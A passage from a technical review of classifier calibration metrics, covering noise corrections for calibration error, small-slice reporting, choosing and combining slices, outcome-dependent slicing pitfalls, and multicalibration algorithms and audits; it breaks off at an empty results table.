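Squared error is easier to correct because noise adds σ² to it on average, and the data provide an estimate of σ². Kumar and colleagues use a correction from meteorology that subtracts this estimate in each bin. If 77 of 100 cases at 80% confidence turn out true, the squared error is 0.0009 and the estimated noise is 0.0018, so the corrected value is −0.0009. The negative value means that the deviation was smaller than chance usually produces. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can be slightly negative on finite data.

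For absolute error, the amount to subtract depends on the true error, which is unknown. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare two ways to estimate this amount. The plug-in method treats the observed error as the true one, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. For the same 77 cases, the observed absolute error is 0.03 and the standard error is about 0.04. If the true error were 0.03, the observed absolute error would average 0.04, so the method subtracts about 0.01, which gives a corrected value of 0.02. This correction is usually too small for a well-calibrated slice, because folding adds most when the true error is zero, and the observed error is nearly always some distance from zero.

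The inversion method estimates the true error as the value that would produce the observed error on average. No true error would produce an average of 0.03, because even a true error of zero produces 0.032, so for an observed error of 0.03 the method returns zero. An observed error of 0.04 becomes 0.029. Analysts can apply either method separately at each point of the calibration curve or to the curve as a whole. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend "global inversion", which shrinks the entire curve by a single factor.

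In simulations with a perfectly calibrated model and samples of 250 to 4,000 cases, the uncorrected index averaged 24.5 per thousand. The plug-in method lowered this to 18.0 when applied point by point and 13.9 when applied globally. Global inversion lowered it to 8.3, a 66% reduction, but the true error was zero.

For miscalibrated models, global inversion lowered the average bias from 8.7 to 2.4 per thousand, but individual estimates hardly improved. Their average distance from the truth fell from 12.7 to 12.4, and when the curve was smoothed differently, that distance rose from 10.9 to 12.0. The method tends to overcorrect when miscalibration is moderate or large. In the GUSTO table, it lowers the poorly calibrated model's index on 500 patients to 14.4, below the full-sample value of 15.8. The correction is therefore most useful when the raw index is close to its noise floor.

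Global inversion could also improve confidence intervals. An ordinary bootstrap interval for ECE or the integrated index can't include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because every resample gives a positive value. With global inversion applied to each resample, some values can be exactly zero, and so can the lower end of the interval. Nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

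*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of absolute calibration error is unbiased, however large the sample, so no correction can be perfect. With n yes-or-no outcomes, the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true rate. Polynomials are smooth, so none can match the absolute error, which has a sharp corner at zero.

Their own estimator tends to be too low instead. It splits the data into five parts and uses four to predict whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. It then averages outcome minus confidence over the fifth part, reversing the sign wherever it predicted overconfidence. A wrong prediction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. In tests on 176 two-category classifiers with simulated outcomes, most estimators that used the same data for fitting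 and scoring were too high in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of the new method. But the test sets had at least 915 cases. On a slice of 100, the predicted directions would often be wrong, and the estimate could be far too low.

### Light and dark skin

*Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily sample-size bias can be mistaken for unfairness. The researchers trained a classifier to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs from a Brazilian collection, in which light-skinned cases outnumber dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. Across 25 train-test splits, the classifier separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but many of the calibration measures showed better calibration for light-skinned patients. When the researchers randomly reduced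 the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

Matching the sample sizes removes the bias from the comparison, because noise now inflates both groups' scores by a similar amount. But it also makes the light-skinned group's score less precise, so the test is more likely to miss a real difference. The gap could have disappeared for either reason.

To separate these explanations, Ricci Lara and colleagues created a million artificial cases with known true probabilities, distorted the scores by fixed amounts, and computed the calibration measures on samples of different sizes. The data had no groups, and the true calibration was the same at every sample size. Lost power would make the results more scattered without moving their average, while bias would move the average. The average ECE rose as the samples shrank, most clearly when the scores were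 perfectly calibrated, which points to bias. The same effect appeared in the photographs, where most calibration measures differed significantly between the full light-skinned test set and a smaller random sample of it.

Sample size alone can therefore produce a gap like the one the researchers first saw. But this doesn't show that the classifier is equally well calibrated for both groups, because a large difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The collection records skin tone for 1,494 images, so only about 70 of them can show dark skin, and holding out a fifth for testing would leave about 14 per test set. With 14 cases, the 95% interval for a signed error extends roughly 0.2 on either side of the estimate. The 25 splits also reuse the same 70 or so images, so they add little new information about dark-skinned patients.

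### Reporting a small slice

The simplest remedy is to report each slice's signed error with its confidence interval, because a small sample widens the interval but doesn't bias the error. If the error has the same direction throughout the slice, detecting it also takes less data with signed error than with ECE. About 3,100 cases, each predicted with 80% confidence, give an 80% chance of detecting a signed error of 0.02, whereas Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a similar error reliably with ECE. Opposite errors at different confidence levels can still cancel, as they did in the law questions, so the analyst may want to calculate signed error separately for high-confidence and low-confidence cases.

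*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) has an example in which the signed error revealed a problem that ECE had obscured. A language model answered 300 questions by searching for information in up to six steps, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The ECE was 0.125 over all steps and 2.3 times as high at the worst step. A simulated predictor with perfect calibration at every step had a median ratio of 2.2, and 95% of its ratios fell between 1.13 and 5.02. The observed ratio was therefore no evidence that calibration differed between steps.

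The signed errors showed that the model was underconfident in the early steps (+0.096, 95% interval +0.041 to +0.149) and overconfident in the late steps (−0.286, 95% interval −0.415 to −0.144). Recalibrating all the steps together lowered the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the errors in the late steps almost unchanged.

Simulations like this one can also estimate the noise floor of any calibration measure. The analyst keeps the classifier's confidences, repeatedly draws simulated outcomes with those probabilities, and recomputes the measure for each draw. A slice's ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it lies well above the simulated values.

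Another way to allow for sample size is to divide a slice's error by its expected noise. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with a measure based on running totals of the errors instead of bins. The result measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not the size of the error. At 80% confidence, an error of 0.02 on 10,000 cases is 5 times the expected noise, while an error of 0.10 on 100 cases is 2.5 times, even though the larger error would matter more to users.

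Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest proper scores for groups with very few cases. A proper score, such as the Brier score, is a loss that a forecaster minimises on average by giving the true probability. The Brier score is a plain average over cases, so its expected value doesn't depend on the number of cases, but it is higher when the cases are harder. A perfectly calibrated slice scores 0.16 if every case has a confidence of 0.80 and 0.24 if every confidence is 0.60. To isolate calibration, Ricci Lara and colleagues measured how much the score improved after recalibration on separate data, and this improvement barely changed with sample size.

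However, they fitted one recalibration rule to all skin tones together, so their measure detects only errors that a global rule can fix. In the earlier example of two slices with opposite errors, the improvement would be zero in both. Detecting those errors would require fitting a separate rule for each slice on other cases from that slice, and a small slice may not have enough cases for both fitting and evaluation.

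A minimum slice size keeps the noisiest estimates out of the comparison. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) suggests requiring more than about nine cases, but ten cases at 80% confidence still have a noise floor of 0.10. It is better to base the minimum on the size of error that matters. Keeping the noise floor at 0.01 takes about 1,000 cases with one bin and 10,000 with ten bins.

Leaving small slices out of the report can hide the worst problems. The agent study computed ECE only for steps with at least 30 cases, which excluded steps five and six, where the signed errors were largest. Only 15 runs reached step six, and two succeeded. The model's average confidence there was about 0.45, so the signed error was −0.32, too large to attribute to chance even with 15 cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore recommends reporting the signed error of small slices along with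 the number of cases, even when there are too few to compute a meaningful ECE.

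## Choosing which slices to examine

Test data are limited and estimates from small slices are noisy, so an analyst has to choose which slices to examine. Before computing anything, the analyst decides which attributes to use, how finely to divide each one, which ones to combine, and how to handle attributes that were not recorded.

### Which attributes to use

An attribute is worth slicing by if errors within its slices would change what somebody does. For example, doctors can use a patient's predicted risk of diabetes to decide whether to order a test. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), a model that didn't use race or ethnicity predicted risks that were too low for racial minorities (a positive signed error). Such errors can leave people below the screening threshold when their actual risk justifies a test.

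Excluding an attribute from the classifier's inputs therefore doesn't justify omitting it from the audit. Other inputs can also carry the same information. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that where people live can be a proxy for their ethnicity.

The right attributes to slice by depend on the problem, and they can change. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Shoe size normally doesn't matter, but if size 8 shoes became very hard to find, the people who wear them would become a group with a shared problem. Similarly, a hospital with one scanner has no reason to slice by scanner, but it may have one after buying a second.

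### How finely to cut

Diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients, but US health records typically code both as "Asian". A model that gave everyone in this category the same average risk would underestimate it for Indian patients and overestimate it for Chinese patients, and the two errors would cancel.

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much performance varies within these broad categories. They tested five risk scores for outcomes such as hospital admission or a return visit within 72 hours, using 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital whose records divide four broad racial groups into 26 narrower ones. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between groups. On several measures, for example, it varied more among the five Asian subgroups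 than among Asian, Black, white and Hispanic patients.

Most of these measures concerned error rates and how well the scores ranked patients. Calibration error also varied significantly among the narrow groups, but this is harder to interpret because small samples inflate calibration error and the groups ranged from 774 to about 225,000 visits.

Dividing patients into narrow groups also makes error estimates less precise. Korean patients made the 774 visits, and about 3% of all visits led to a return within 72 hours, so an analyst could expect only about 23 returns. Even if the test set included all 774 visits, the 95% interval for the signed error would extend 1.2 percentage points on either side, which is large relative to an average risk of 3%. Many patients can't be assigned to a narrow group, because 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients reported only the broad category.

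*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the same trade-off for an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer was identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. Loosening the criteria for inclusion adds more cases, but they are less similar to Alice.

The smallest error worth finding sets the minimum slice size, which limits the number of slices. For predictions made at 80% confidence, an analyst needs about 500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a signed error of 0.05. A test set of 10,000 cases can therefore support about 20 equal slices that don't overlap. If only errors of 0.10 matter, 125 cases per slice are enough, and the same test set can support 80 slices. If the analyst has to merge slices to reach the minimum size, the safest ones to merge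 are those whose errors probably have the same sign.

### Two attributes that look fine separately

Errors can cancel even when the analyst slices by every relevant attribute, if the slices use only one attribute at a time. Suppose two clinics each use two scanners, X and Y, and a classifier reads the scans. Staff at clinic 1 know scanner X better, and staff at clinic 2 know scanner Y better. The classifier is more accurate on scans from the machine the staff know better. There are 250 scans for each combination of clinic and scanner, and the classifier's confidence is 0.80 on all 1,000. The table shows its accuracy, with the signed error in brackets.

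| | Scanner X | Scanner Y | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 90% (+0.10) | 70% (−0.10) | 80% (0.00) |
| Clinic 2 | 70% (−0.10) | 90% (+0.10) | 80% (0.00) |
| Both clinics | 80% (0.00) | 80% (0.00) | 80% (0.00) |

Slicing by clinic alone or by scanner alone reveals nothing, but each of the four clinic-scanner cells is off by 10 points. The cells are large enough for this error to be detectable, since the 95% interval extends 4 points either side of the estimate in the 90% cells and 6 points in the 70% cells.

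Kearns, Neel and colleagues (*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, 2017) use the same pattern to illustrate unfair decisions. Their imaginary classifier approves all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. They also found a milder version in real data on communities and crime. They trained a classifier to have similar false positive rates in 36 groups, two for each of 18 protected attributes. They then searched groups defined by a weighted sum of those attributes and found one whose false positive rate was substantially different.

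Stewart discusses a court case about whether a discrimination claim can be based on such a combination. General Motors had hired women before 1964, but no Black women. In a later recession it laid off the newest employees first, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued, and the court ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both".

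Conversely, Stewart proves that a classifier calibrated in every cell is also calibrated for each attribute separately, because a larger slice's error is a weighted average of its cells' errors. The larger slices are still worth testing because they make it easier to detect an error that is the same everywhere. If the classifier were overconfident by 0.03 on every scan, the error would be about 2.3 standard errors from zero across all 1,000 scans but only 1.1 in a single cell. Analysts should therefore test both when resources allow.

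### How quickly combinations multiply

With p attributes of K values each, a slice can fix any attribute at one of its K values or leave it open. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) counts the resulting groups as a sum over the number of attributes fixed, j, which simplifies:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\binom{p}{j}K^{j}=(K+1)^{p}-1$$

Subtracting 1 at the end excludes the slice that leaves every attribute open, which is the whole dataset. The table gives the counts for attributes with two values and the average number of cases per cell in a test set of 10,000.

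| Attributes | One-attribute slices | Cells | All slices | Cases per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 242 | 312 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 10 |
| 18 | 36 | 262,144 | 387,420,488 | 0.04 |

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) observes that this growth destroys the statistical power that made testing groups attractive. Some measures fill in for missing data in sparse cells with a prior, which is an assumption about the likely rate. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), the result depends on the prior and becomes uninformative when there are many attributes.

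A reasonable compromise is to examine only single attributes and pairs. Ten two-valued attributes give 20 single slices and 180 pairs, and if the values are evenly spread, each pair has about 2,500 of the 10,000 cases. This would find the scanner problem, but the same cancellation can happen among three attributes. If the classifier is right 90% of the time when an even number of the three are present and 70% of the time when an odd number are, every one-attribute and two-attribute slice has 80% accuracy. The analyst can add a few larger combinations that they have a specific reason to suspect. Some algorithms can also check large families of overlapping groups without listing every group.

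### When nobody recorded the attribute

The attribute needed to define a slice is sometimes missing from the data. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) gives two common reasons: privacy rules may restrict access to the attribute, as they do for US health records, or whoever collected the data may have thought it unnecessary.

One solution is a proxy, a second model that guesses group membership from the recorded data. Someone trains it on other data where membership is known, and reports how often it is wrong. Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how far the proxy can mislead the analyst:

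$$\text{error}(\text{true group})\;\le\;\text{error}(\text{proxy group})+\min\bigl(e,\sqrt{e\,M}\bigr)$$

Here e is the share of people whom the proxy assigns to the wrong group, and M is the classifier's average squared error. The limit holds for the size of the signed error and for a version of ECE, whichever people the proxy misassigns.

The limit is loose for small groups because these errors are averages over the whole population, with everyone outside the group counted as zero. The error within the group is the population-scale error divided by the group's share of the population. Suppose M is 0.16, the proxy is wrong about 4% of people, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the proxy group. The error for the true group is then at most 0.04 on the population scale. If the group makes up 20% of the population, the signed error within it could be as large as 0.20 in either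 direction. Guaranteeing that this error is at most 0.05 would require a proxy that is wrong about at most 1% of people.

Recording the attribute for a random sample may be easier than using a proxy. If a group makes up 20% of the population, a sample of 2,000 contains about 400 of its members. When the classifier's confidence is 80%, that gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 either side of the estimated signed error.

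### Slices that depend on the outcome

A slice's rule must not refer to the outcome, but some attributes that are easy to look up in a test set contain it. Suppose every case has a 70% chance of being positive and the model predicts 70% every time, which is exactly right. Among 1,000 cases, about 700 turn out positive. In a slice of those 700, the observed frequency is 100% and the confidence is 70%, so the signed error is +0.30. In the slice of 300 negative cases, the signed error is −0.70. Neither error measures the model's reliability, since the positive cases in any dataset have a signed error of one minus their average confidence, which can't be negative.

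Raising every score from 0.70 to 1.00 would remove the apparent error in the positive slice but make the model overconfident by 0.30 overall. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem in public life, where people tend to judge forecasters only after an extreme event such as a financial crisis. This can make even the best available forecasts look poor, while a forecaster who always exaggerates the danger looks good.

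Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to show that checking a forecast on the products that sold best and worst can make it look biased even if it is perfectly calibrated. Every product that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so the forecast was too high for all of them. The products that sold best include many that had an unusually good day, so their forecasts tend to be too low. Tichy recommends grouping products by the forecast instead, as a reliability diagram does.

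For classifiers, the most common form of this mistake is probably slicing by true class. Suppose an image classifier is given 1,000 blurry photographs and labels each one "cat" with 70% confidence, and 700 are cats and 300 are lynxes. The classifier is calibrated on these photographs, but slicing by true class makes it look underconfident on the cats, where it is always right, and severely overconfident on the lynxes, where it is always wrong. The analyst should slice by predicted class, which is known before anyone checks the true class. All 1,000 photographs then fall in the "cat" slice, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

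Slicing by observed difficulty causes similar trouble, even when the difficulty is measured by another model's mistakes, because both models are graded against the same correct answers. If a second classifier also labels every photograph "cat", it gets exactly the 300 lynxes wrong. Difficulty is a sound basis for a slice when it comes from something fixed in advance, such as an examiner's rating or the margin of error in Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death. Disagreement between two models is also acceptable, because measuring it doesn't require the correct answers.

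There are legitimate reasons to compare groups of people who had the same outcome, but the comparison doesn't test calibration. Stewart describes the best-known case, an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high risk score. (The analysis used rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, which can introduce a bias of its own.)

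A perfectly calibrated tool can produce such a gap. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.20 and 20% reoffend, and everyone in another has a score of 0.60 and 60% reoffend. Among the people who don't reoffend, the average score is three times as high in the second group. Stewart cites a proof that a calibrated classifier can equalise these error rates only if the groups have the same underlying rate or every prediction is perfect.

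### Which group a person belongs to

Even when slices aren't defined by the outcome, every case belongs to many of them, and the outcome may be more common in some than in others. To give one person a probability, somebody has to choose which group's frequency to use, and the data alone don't determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to attack a popular argument about fairness. The argument is that if risk scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score means the same thing for Black and white people, so a judge or doctor can take it at face value. Hu imagines eight equally large groups, one for each combination of race, age (20 or 35) and sex. Everyone has a risk score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome, but the share of people who have the outcome differs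 between groups.

| | Men, 35 | Women, 35 | Men, 20 | Women, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, since the average is 80% in both rows. They are also calibrated by age and for each combination of race and age. But 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women have the outcome, so the signed error is +0.125 for men and −0.125 for women.

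Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her probability is 80% if she counts as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if she counts as a woman, and 70% if she counts as all three. A judge who knows that the scores are calibrated by race still doesn't know which figure to use. Another fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the figure again, so even the narrowest of these groups isn't clearly the right one. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up its frequency and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to provide.

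Hu also argues that no imperfect classifier can be calibrated within every group, because a group can always be formed from the cases it got wrong. Stewart proves a similar result by putting each person in a group of one, where the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Neither result undermines slice analysis, because a group made of errors depends on the outcome, and a group of one provides almost no evidence about the underlying chance. If every case truly has a 70% chance and the model predicts 70%, the model is often wrong, but no rule that ignores the outcome can pick out a slice with a different underlying rate. Kearns and colleagues likewise reject groups defined by the classifier's mistakes, and test only groups above a minimum size that a simple rule on the attributes can describe.

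But Emily's case doesn't depend on that step, and Hu is right that calibration within one grouping can't determine what her score means. The best reply is that a slice analysis doesn't have to, because it tests a classifier. A slice can be the right one for a particular decision without being the only right description of the people in it. Hu allows for this in a footnote, accepting that people who use calibration as a diagnostic have little reason to change their minds.

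In the scanner example, a manager planning how many follow-up appointments clinic 1 will need for misread scans should use the clinic slice, because the predicted 20% error rate will hold as long as the clinic keeps using both scanners equally. A radiologist at clinic 1 who double-checks any scan with less than a 75% chance of being read correctly should use the cell for scanner Y, where the true chance is 70%. Both slices are correct for these decisions, although they give different frequencies for the same scan.

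This reply makes the analyst responsible for the choice of slices. Hu discusses an example in which a model treats older drivers with good credit too harshly and older drivers with bad credit too leniently, so that the errors cancel out for older drivers as a group. The model still treats each older driver with good credit too harshly. An analyst who reports only the result for older drivers should be able to explain why no decision depends on dividing them further by credit.

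When no decision points to a particular slice, Roth and Tolbert recommend looking at the cases where two models disagree. Suppose a second classifier gives 0.90 to scans from the familiar machine at each clinic and 0.70 to the rest. Both classifiers look perfectly calibrated when the analyst slices by clinic or by scanner, but their scores differ on every scan. The analyst collects the 500 scans that the second classifier scored 0.90 and finds that 90% of its answers are correct. If the two classifiers gave the same answers, the first is underconfident on these scans by 0.10. The analyst has found half of the problem without knowing that the combination of clinic and scanner caused it.

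## Checking many overlapping groups at once

Combining attributes quickly produces more overlapping slices than anyone can test one by one. Multicalibration requires a classifier to be approximately calibrated within every group in a stated family. An algorithm can correct a classifier until it meets that requirement. A related test only checks whether any group is badly calibrated, which takes much less data than correcting the classifier.

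### The requirement

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. The analyst chooses a family of groups, 𝒞, and a tolerance α, such as 0.05. A classifier is α-multicalibrated on the family if, for every group S in 𝒞 and every confidence value v,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f(X)\mid X\in S,\ f(X)=v\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

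The definition exempts up to a share α of each group's members, because some confidence values occur too rarely to check.

This is stricter than requiring a small signed error in each group, because errors at different confidence values can't cancel out as they did in the law questions.

The family can contain every group that a certain kind of rule can pick out, such as a combination of up to four attributes or a small decision tree, so the groups don't have to be listed individually. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model assigns the same low chance of repayment to everyone in a poor community. The model may be calibrated for the community as a whole and still be wrong about the members who could repay. If any rule in the family can identify those members from the recorded data, a multicalibrated model's predictions for them must be right on average.

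### Correcting one cell at a time

The algorithm divides the confidence scale into bins and treats each combination of a group and a bin as a cell. It looks for a cell whose signed error exceeds the tolerance in either direction and adds that error to the confidence of every case in the cell. It then repeats the search with the new scores and stops when every cell large enough to check is within the tolerance.

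Because the groups overlap, correcting the model's confidence on one group can make it less accurate on another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.80. Half the questions are about chemistry, and half of each subject's questions are in Swahili. The model gets 50% of the chemistry questions in Swahili right and 80% of all the others. The family contains two groups, "chemistry" and "Swahili". The table shows the model's confidence after each correction and its mean squared distance from the true rates.

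| | Chemistry, Swahili | Chemistry, other languages | Other subjects, Swahili | Other subjects, other languages | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0225 |
| First shift | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0113 |
| Second shift | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0056 |
| Third shift | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

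The signed error for chemistry is −0.15, so the first shift lowers all the chemistry scores to 0.65. This makes the previously correct scores for chemistry questions in other languages too low. But it also separates the chemistry questions from other questions that had the same score. The Swahili questions at 0.65 are therefore all chemistry questions. Their signed error is −0.15, so the second shift lowers their scores to 0.50. The chemistry questions still at 0.65 have a signed error of +0.15, so the third shift raises their scores back to 0.80.

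The algorithm can't go round in circles, because every shift lowers the mean squared error. If a cell's signed error is e, adding e to its scores lowers the average squared error within the cell by

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(Y-f-e)^2]=2e\,\mathbb{E}[Y-f]-e^2=e^2$$

Each shift lowers the mean squared error over the whole dataset by e² times the cell's share of the data. The algorithm only shifts cells whose error exceeds α, so each reduction is at least α² times that share. The first shift in the table covers half the data and lowers the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.0113. Since the mean squared error can't fall below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop.

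Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, there are ten bins, and every group makes up at least 10% of the data. Under Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' rule, the smallest cell worth checking then has a 0.0005 share of the data. If the algorithm starts with a confidence of 0.5 for everyone, it could need up to 200,000 shifts, but only if every shift were as small as the rules allow.

The finished classifier consists of the original scores and an ordered list of corrections. To apply the corrections, it must determine which groups each new case belongs to. An attribute recorded only for the test set is therefore enough for an audit, but not for this kind of repair.

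### The cost in data

The argument above uses true averages, but the algorithm has to estimate them from a sample. Each correction changes the cells that the algorithm checks next, so if it keeps reusing the same sample, it will start correcting chance patterns. Drawing a new sample for every correction would avoid this but would require a great deal of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict the information the algorithm gets from a single sample. For each cell, it receives either confirmation that the current average is close enough to the true rate or, if not, a slightly noisy estimate of that rate. This method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what a published result reveals about any one person.

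With this method, the number of labelled cases needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

where |𝒞| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. (The formula leaves out a constant and some smaller terms, so it shows how the requirement grows but gives no actual sample size.) Adding groups is cheap, since going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm. Precision is expensive. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45, and allowing groups a quarter of the size multiplies it by 8. If the analyst requires only a small signed error in each group, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 4.

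Computing time is a separate obstacle, because checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. This is impractical for a family such as "all small decision trees". The alternative is to train a model to predict the classifier's current errors from the case's attributes, and to correct the classifier wherever that model succeeds. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory in which the learner must do slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the family does. For rich families, researchers believe that no fast method exists for the worst cases.

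### Testing without repairing

An auditor may only need to know whether any group is badly calibrated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* Its null hypothesis is that the classifier's confidence is within a chosen tolerance of the true probability for every individual, a condition they call strong calibration.

The test splits the labelled data in two. On the first part, the auditor trains several models to predict the classifier's signed error from each case's attributes and the classifier's confidence. For each model, the auditor sorts the second part, the audit sample, by predicted error, with the cases that look most underconfident first, and keeps a running total down the list. Each case adds its actual error beyond the tolerance, weighted by its predicted error. If the classifier is underconfident in some region and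 the error models have found it, the total climbs at the start of the list and then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest running total that any of the error models produces. A second test looks for overconfidence in the same way.

Sorting makes the test sensitive to small groups. Suppose an audit sample has 1,000 cases, and the classifier is 80% confident in each. It is right 95% of the time on 100 of them and 80% of the time on the rest. The overall signed error is 0.015, only 1.2 standard errors from zero. If the error model puts those 100 cases first, their signed error of 0.15 is 3.75 standard errors from zero. Even if it only places them somewhere in the first 200, the signed error of those 200 is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

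Every possible cut-off in the list defines a subgroup, so the test checks many subgroups at once. To allow for this, the auditor simulates outcomes from a classifier whose errors are exactly at the tolerance, finds the highest peak in each simulation, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the peak in the real data is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. Because the error models are trained without the outcomes in the audit sample, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however bad those models are. A bad error model only makes the test more likely to miss a problem. Feng and colleagues also give a version that rotates the split, so that every case is used for both training and testing. Its guarantee holds only for large samples, but it controlled the false-alarm rate in simulations with as few as 100 cases.

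On simulated data with ten input variables, the new test had higher power, meaning a higher chance of detecting real miscalibration, than five other tests in every setting. Tests that sorted cases only by the classifier's confidence did worst, and methods based on running or total scores sometimes had twice the power of similar methods that used bins. However, the miscalibrated region always covered at least 30% of the cases, so these simulations give little evidence of the test's power for a group that makes up 2% of them.

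The type of error model also mattered. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was usually the best at finding the errors of a logistic regression. But it was poor at finding the errors of another random forest, which had already captured the patterns that this kind of model can detect. Kernel logistic regression, which fits smooth functions of the inputs, was usually better at finding a random forest's errors. Including several kinds of error model reduces statistical power only slightly, because the loss grows with the logarithm of their number.

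Feng and colleagues then audited two real classifiers with a tolerance of 0.05. The first, a random forest, predicts whether patients at a San Francisco hospital will be readmitted within 30 days. Using 2,000 to 8,000 patients, the test detected overconfidence. The running total rose briefly and then dropped, which suggests that the problem was limited to a small subgroup. The prediction itself contributed most to the result, followed by the number of contacts a patient had had with the hospital. The second classifier, a neural network that flags toxic online comments, was underconfident. Its running total rose steadily, a sign of a widespread problem. The second most important variable was whether the comment mentioned Black people.

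Methods that repair a classifier across many groups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. The test needs fewer because it only has to find one clearly miscalibrated region, while a repair has to estimate the right correction in every cell. Even if the test finds nothing, the classifier may still be miscalibrated in a region that the error models failed to learn.

### An audit of skin-cancer models

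In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the winner of a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. The winning entry combines 18 types of neural network. They tested it on the competition's 10,982 test images (261 showing melanomas) and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre (95 showing melanomas). They also tested two of the entry's component networks separately.

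The test rejected calibration in both directions for all three models on both datasets. On the competition images, the statistic for the full model was 127 for overconfidence and 8 for underconfidence, so it mainly overestimated the risk of cancer. On the New York images, the two statistics were about equal, at 9.3 and 9.5. Miscalibration isn't surprising here, because the competition ranked entries by how well their scores separated melanomas from harmless lesions, which a model can do perfectly even if all its probabilities are too high.

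To see which attributes mattered, Dominique and colleagues shuffled each one and measured how far the test statistic fell. Age ranked second, after the model's own prediction, in 11 of the 12 tests. In the other test, the second-ranked attribute was whether the image came from the hospital in Barcelona. Skin tone was not a strong factor.

Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so a rejection shows only that calibration isn't perfect, and with thousands of images even a trivial calibration error can cause a rejection. The ranking doesn't show at which ages the model is overconfident or by how much. Finding that out would require an ordinary slice analysis with signed errors by age band.

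The finding on skin tone is close to uninformative. Only the New York dataset records skin tone, on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. That dataset has 22 images of skin type IV, including three melanomas, and none of types V or VI. Shuffling an attribute can't change the statistic much when so few cases have the values of interest. Dominique and colleagues list the lack of darker skin among the possible explanations.

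### How often correction helps

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) was the first broad study of whether correcting calibration for many groups is worthwhile. Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two language datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women in census data, or online comments that mention Muslims. They compared the smooth calibration error (smECE) of the worst group before and after correction.

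The table gives four of the results. The multicalibration column shows results for the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Isotonic regression is the global rule described earlier, which has no access to the groups.

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
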